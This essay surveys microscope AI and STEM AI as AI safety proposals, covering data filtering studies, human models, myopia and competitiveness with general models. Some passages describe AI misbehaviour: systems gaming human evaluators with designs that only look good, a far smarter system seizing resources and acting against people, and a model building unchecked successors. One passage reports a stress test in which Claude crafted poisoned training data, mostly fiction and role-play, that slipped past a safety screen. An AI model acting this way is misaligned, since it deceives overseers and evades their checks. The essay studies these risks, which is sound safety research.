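Hubinger divided the possible uses of advanced AI by how many decisions they require and how quickly. Microscope AI would be little use for controlling a robot's fingers, or for routine decisions too numerous to pay a person to make each one. He was more hopeful about small numbers of important decisions, such as those in running a company or doing AI research, because the cost of keeping a person in charge is small compared with what is at stake. Customers and business partners might even pay extra to deal with a human.

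His view of routine decisions may be too pessimistic, because people can sometimes build what they learn into a simple tool. Goodfire's classifier could score any number of blood samples without a person studying each one, and without the 7-billion-parameter model. Hubinger allowed for something like this when he suggested that microscope AI could give people the knowledge to build other systems safely. This approach works only when the useful knowledge fits into a small program, which is unlikely for a job like driving or customer service.

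Large decisions raise a different difficulty, because the predictor may not have learned anything that applies to them. A chief executive deciding whether to enter a new market needs to predict the results of a choice the company has never made. A predictor trained on business records might forecast ordinary quarters well but, like the orbit model, contain no theory that covers the new case. AI research is also hard to class as a use with few decisions. Choosing a research direction is a large decision, but pursuing it means writing code, running experiments, finding out why they failed and trying again. A microscope could improve the choice of direction, but an agent could also do the work that follows.

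Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the general argument for agents. Part of the argument is economic. A system that only informs people has to wait for them to act, so a business that lets its system act directly will be faster and cheaper. The essay also argues that agents will be better at learning and reasoning, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next, or how long to think about a problem. If so, agents would keep this advantage even when a human makes the final decision, since a person using microscope AI would be relying on a system that had learned less.

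According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah mostly agreed with Gwern and thought microscopes unlikely to compete, but had not entirely given up on them. He thought the field might come to value understanding its models over beating benchmarks, and that interpretability could attract researchers who lack the computing power to train the largest models. ProtoMech, a university project on a very small model, is the sort of work he had in mind.

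He also thought microscopes had a chance if the tools became very good and the leading group of AI developers was far ahead of its rivals. That group might be able to do without agents for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to align them. The lead matters because useful microscopes don't give anyone a reason to stop building agents. A company that learns something valuable from inside a model can give that knowledge to an agent, and a rival that does so would have the benefits of both the microscope and the agent.

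## STEM AI: training on science alone and keeping people out of the model

Users of STEM AI don't have to extract knowledge from a network themselves, but its safety depends on keeping the model from learning about people.

The argument for this restriction comes from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wanted more practical research on systems that work without human models, a term they used to include any learned representation of what people want.

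### Why keep people out of the model

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking a system's work. For example, planners might test an AI system on invented cities before having it design a mass transit network for a new one, and find that its designs look sensible and come with supporting figures. If the system has learned about transport but not about planners, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what planners approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, which could be easier than finding a good one. They compare this to a student studying past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the student knows the material.

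Removing the human model leaves part of the problem in place. If planners reject flawed designs and adjust the system until they see no more flaws, they are also selecting for flaws they can't see. But this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when they revise the system, not throughout its training.

Ordinary programming mistakes also become more dangerous when a system knows what people value. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a reversed sign, which would make a system pursue the opposite of its goal. OpenAI made this mistake in 2019 while training GPT-2 on human ratings. The model learned to write fluent text of the kind people rated worst, and the researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The same mistake in a puzzle solver would produce bad solutions to puzzles. The essay also raises the moral concern that a sufficiently detailed simulation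 of a person might be able to suffer.

In a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, published in 2021, Garrabrant gave a reason he had come to consider stronger than any in the essay. He thought that with twenty years of effort, inspectors might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing legitimate reasoning about people from reasoning meant to manipulate them. Inspectors might therefore be able to enforce a ban on all reasoning about people, but not a ban on manipulation alone.

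Shah replied that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, not on who provides the feedback. He said that iterated amplification, in which a model learns from people who solve problems with the help of its earlier versions, could produce an excellent physics system that knew little about people, whereas a sales and marketing system would learn about them under any method. Garrabrant answered that people in such schemes also judge how the system reasons, and that their judgments contain information about the people making them. Shah agreed, and guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up, but would add only about 1% to a marketing system.

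Developers who supervise a STEM AI's reasoning teach it about its supervisors, but if they judge only its results, it may come to reason in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant wanted research on both risks because no existing plan satisfied him. Shah trusted human oversight more and would not have put resources into STEM AI.

### Choosing the data

A reader of Hubinger's overview conjectured that useful science needs a human perspective. If so, a STEM AI would either model people after all or be bad at science.

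The objection is strong for designing a transit network, which has to suit its passengers, and for running a drug trial, whose results depend on whether patients take their pills. It is weak for predicting a protein's shape or checking a proof, although Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even these problems can reveal something about whoever set them. In the conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested starting from problems that a computer could in principle solve by trying every possibility, and training an AI to solve them quickly, as game programs learn by playing against themselves. Such problems need almost no human text. However, somebody still has to turn a goal such as curing a disease into a set of such problems, and knowledge of people helps most with that step.

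Developers could also start with a broad collection of text and remove what they don't want. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. On questions where the model couldn't compare a list of answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens.

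Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from a language model while trying to keep its knowledge of biology. They did this by removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Discarding whole documents instead produced a model that matched an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The word-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with a slight loss in biology and none in other sciences.

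Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They also tested directing each sensitive subject into a separate module that developers can switch off. For virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, this worked about as well as filtering. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that both filters out medical knowledge and actively suppresses it during training, but the experiments stop at about 1 billion parameters and don't establish that the trends hold for other subjects or larger models.

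These results make the first step of STEM AI more plausible than it was in 2020, but the researchers removed one subject and left nearly everything about people in place, while STEM AI would require keeping the science and removing nearly everything about people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors, which is mildly encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts because only a small share of documents contains them. Knowledge of people is spread much more widely. Even a chemistry paper shows how its writers argue, what they expect readers to doubt and how they present a disappointing result.

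Small leaks can matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. They found that even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective, and warn that much larger models might learn a forbidden subject from the few examples that slip through. A filtered model can also learn during use. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a biology paper with each question, their filtered models could use it to answer. Similarly, users of a STEM AI would reveal something about themselves whenever they described a problem.

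Withholding training data may also be an inefficient way to get good behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that once the training data included synthetic text with positive examples of AI, removing other discussion of AI helped only marginally. But that experiment concerns how a model tends to behave, while STEM AI is meant to limit what a badly behaved model could do.

### Checking that the model stays in its domain

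After choosing the data, developers use transparency tools to make sure that the model isn't thinking about anything outside its domain. They must show that such thinking is absent from the entire network, just as developers of a microscope AI must show that it contains no hidden planning.

Anyone inspecting a STEM AI would also have to decide what counts as modeling people. Rathi and Radford found that a simple probe could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well in their filtered models as in ordinary ones. The filtered models had learned very little medicine but still represented some words as belonging to an unfamiliar field. A similar result for people in a STEM AI could mean either that the AI represents the subject only as unfamiliar or that it has begun to model people.

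Shah thought a system without human models would be fairly safe if it was only somewhat smarter than people. He was much more afraid of a far smarter one, which might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, quickly learn about people and then act against them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this kind of system forever. Another participant asked about a system that reasons about agents in general, which might attack its operators without knowing they were human. Shah would have excluded general reasoning about agency from the permitted domain, but Garrabrant was unsure whether a very powerful system could do without it.

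Even a perfect check on the model's own thoughts wouldn't guarantee safety, because a model that considers only its domain can create other models that consider other subjects. For example, users might ask a STEM AI for the best way to predict chemical reactions, and it might answer with a design for a new learning system. That system could learn about people if somebody trained it on other data. Hubinger considers this a general problem, since a safety guarantee for one model doesn't automatically cover the models it produces, but he thinks it is particularly serious for STEM AI.

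Hubinger's two remedies are to forbid all mesa-optimization, as in microscope AI, or to allow it only if it is fully myopic. Forbidding it would exclude much of what makes a system good at science. A theorem prover searches for proofs, and a chess network learned to look ahead without being programmed to. Myopia is a better fit because a myopic prover chooses each step by a fixed standard, such as whether a proof checker accepts it, and ignores what happens afterwards. It would therefore have no reason to plant a successor that served its later interests.

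It might still write a dangerous program if that program were the best answer to the question. Users would therefore have to treat any learning system it designed as a new AI and check that system separately. Verifying myopia is also an unsolved problem. Hubinger told a reader in 2020 that nobody knew how to do it, although he expected it to be easier than verifying that a model is not deceptive.

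Hubinger hoped that keeping people out of the model would make either condition easier to enforce, because a model that represents agents is more likely to become one. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the same effect but expect it to be small. If they are right, enforcement would depend mostly on the inspection tools.

### Keeping up with general models

Hubinger thought training competitiveness would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with problems in language or robotics. Shah agreed that AI could do some superhuman science without learning about people, and gave the protein program AlphaFold as an example. But he thought this training was unlikely to produce a system that reasons well about science in general. He argued that the system would have to use something like evolution to discover how to reason, and that learning from people who already know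 how is much easier.

Mathematics should be the best field for a STEM AI, because a computer can check the answers. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Its training still relied on a general language model, a version of Google's Gemini, which translated ordinary mathematical problems into Lean for it to practice on. People translated the competition problems by hand.

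By 2026, general models had gone much further. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's general model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Shah's bet looks good here, although a science-only system with similar resources might also have improved enormously and found a proof. A team that avoided general models for mathematics would now be giving up the approach that produced the field's most famous result of the year.

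The proof also weakens the case for restricting a mathematical system. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that a system that knows about people could make bad work look good to human judges. Lean checks proofs mechanically, so that knowledge wouldn't help a model get a bad proof accepted. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they intend, but they can accept a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. Checking the proof doesn't reduce the risk that the model manipulates people in other ways, such as in conversation.

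Specialist models have stayed more competitive in biology. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from amino-acid sequences and laboratory structures, neither of which contains much about human thought. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, extended this to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. A language model trained on biology papers does not replace such a program, but it can run the program, compare the prediction with published results and propose the next experiment. Specialist models can therefore compete at well-defined predictions, while general models are better at connecting those predictions to the rest of the research.

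Restricting the data may also make a model perform worse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random sample of web text with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained for long enough on the whole sample. The larger models even benefited from additional documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. The researchers estimate that the full collection of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at around 10^30 computing operations, far beyond current training runs.

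Those filters removed low-quality text, not text about people, and the tests measured how well the models predicted general and educational text, so the result does not show that novels help a model with chemistry. But it suggests that large models can get some use out of almost any text, and a STEM AI would have to do without most of the text available.

### What a science-only system would be good for

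Despite the restriction, Hubinger thought that a STEM AI might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI by solving protein folding or developing nanotechnology, and might cure major diseases. People who want AI for these benefits could find a STEM AI acceptable. Its owners might even gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to fund careful work on aligning more general systems.

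That last possibility requires a good plan for using the technology. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how someone with an excellent theorem prover, or a machine that builds things atom by atom, would use it to create a better future. In the audience discussion afterward, one person argued that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could surely have gained great influence. Shah doubted it, unless the inventor was already a major power. Another participant observed that gaining power over the world would not by itself make AI safe.

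Hubinger's most serious objection is that a STEM AI can't help with alignment, which he says of no other proposal among the eleven. A STEM AI's safety depends on it not thinking about people, but aligning an AI system with people's wishes requires thinking about them. A STEM AI could therefore speed up computing and make powerful AI easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be safe.

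A STEM AI might still be able to do some of the work, such as proving that software meets a formal specification or solving mathematical problems that arise in interpretability. But someone else would have to work out which specification describes what people want.

A STEM AI would struggle with some current alignment research. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, a stress test that Anthropic published in October, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that could pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practice against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Researchers need to know about this weakness to fix it, and a model that had never read a story would have been poorly equipped to find it.

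Hubinger suggested that developers could use a STEM AI to work on technologies that might help with alignment indirectly. His example was whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Someone in the discussion with Garrabrant and Shah imagined copying a group of AI safety researchers and letting them work for a hundred virtual years in five real minutes. The STEM AI would supply the scanners and computers but wouldn't need to understand people, because the copies would. Hubinger thought it was quite unclear whether this was possible or would help. Developers would also have to find out whether a copy still reasoned like the original and cared about the same things, which the STEM AI could not judge.
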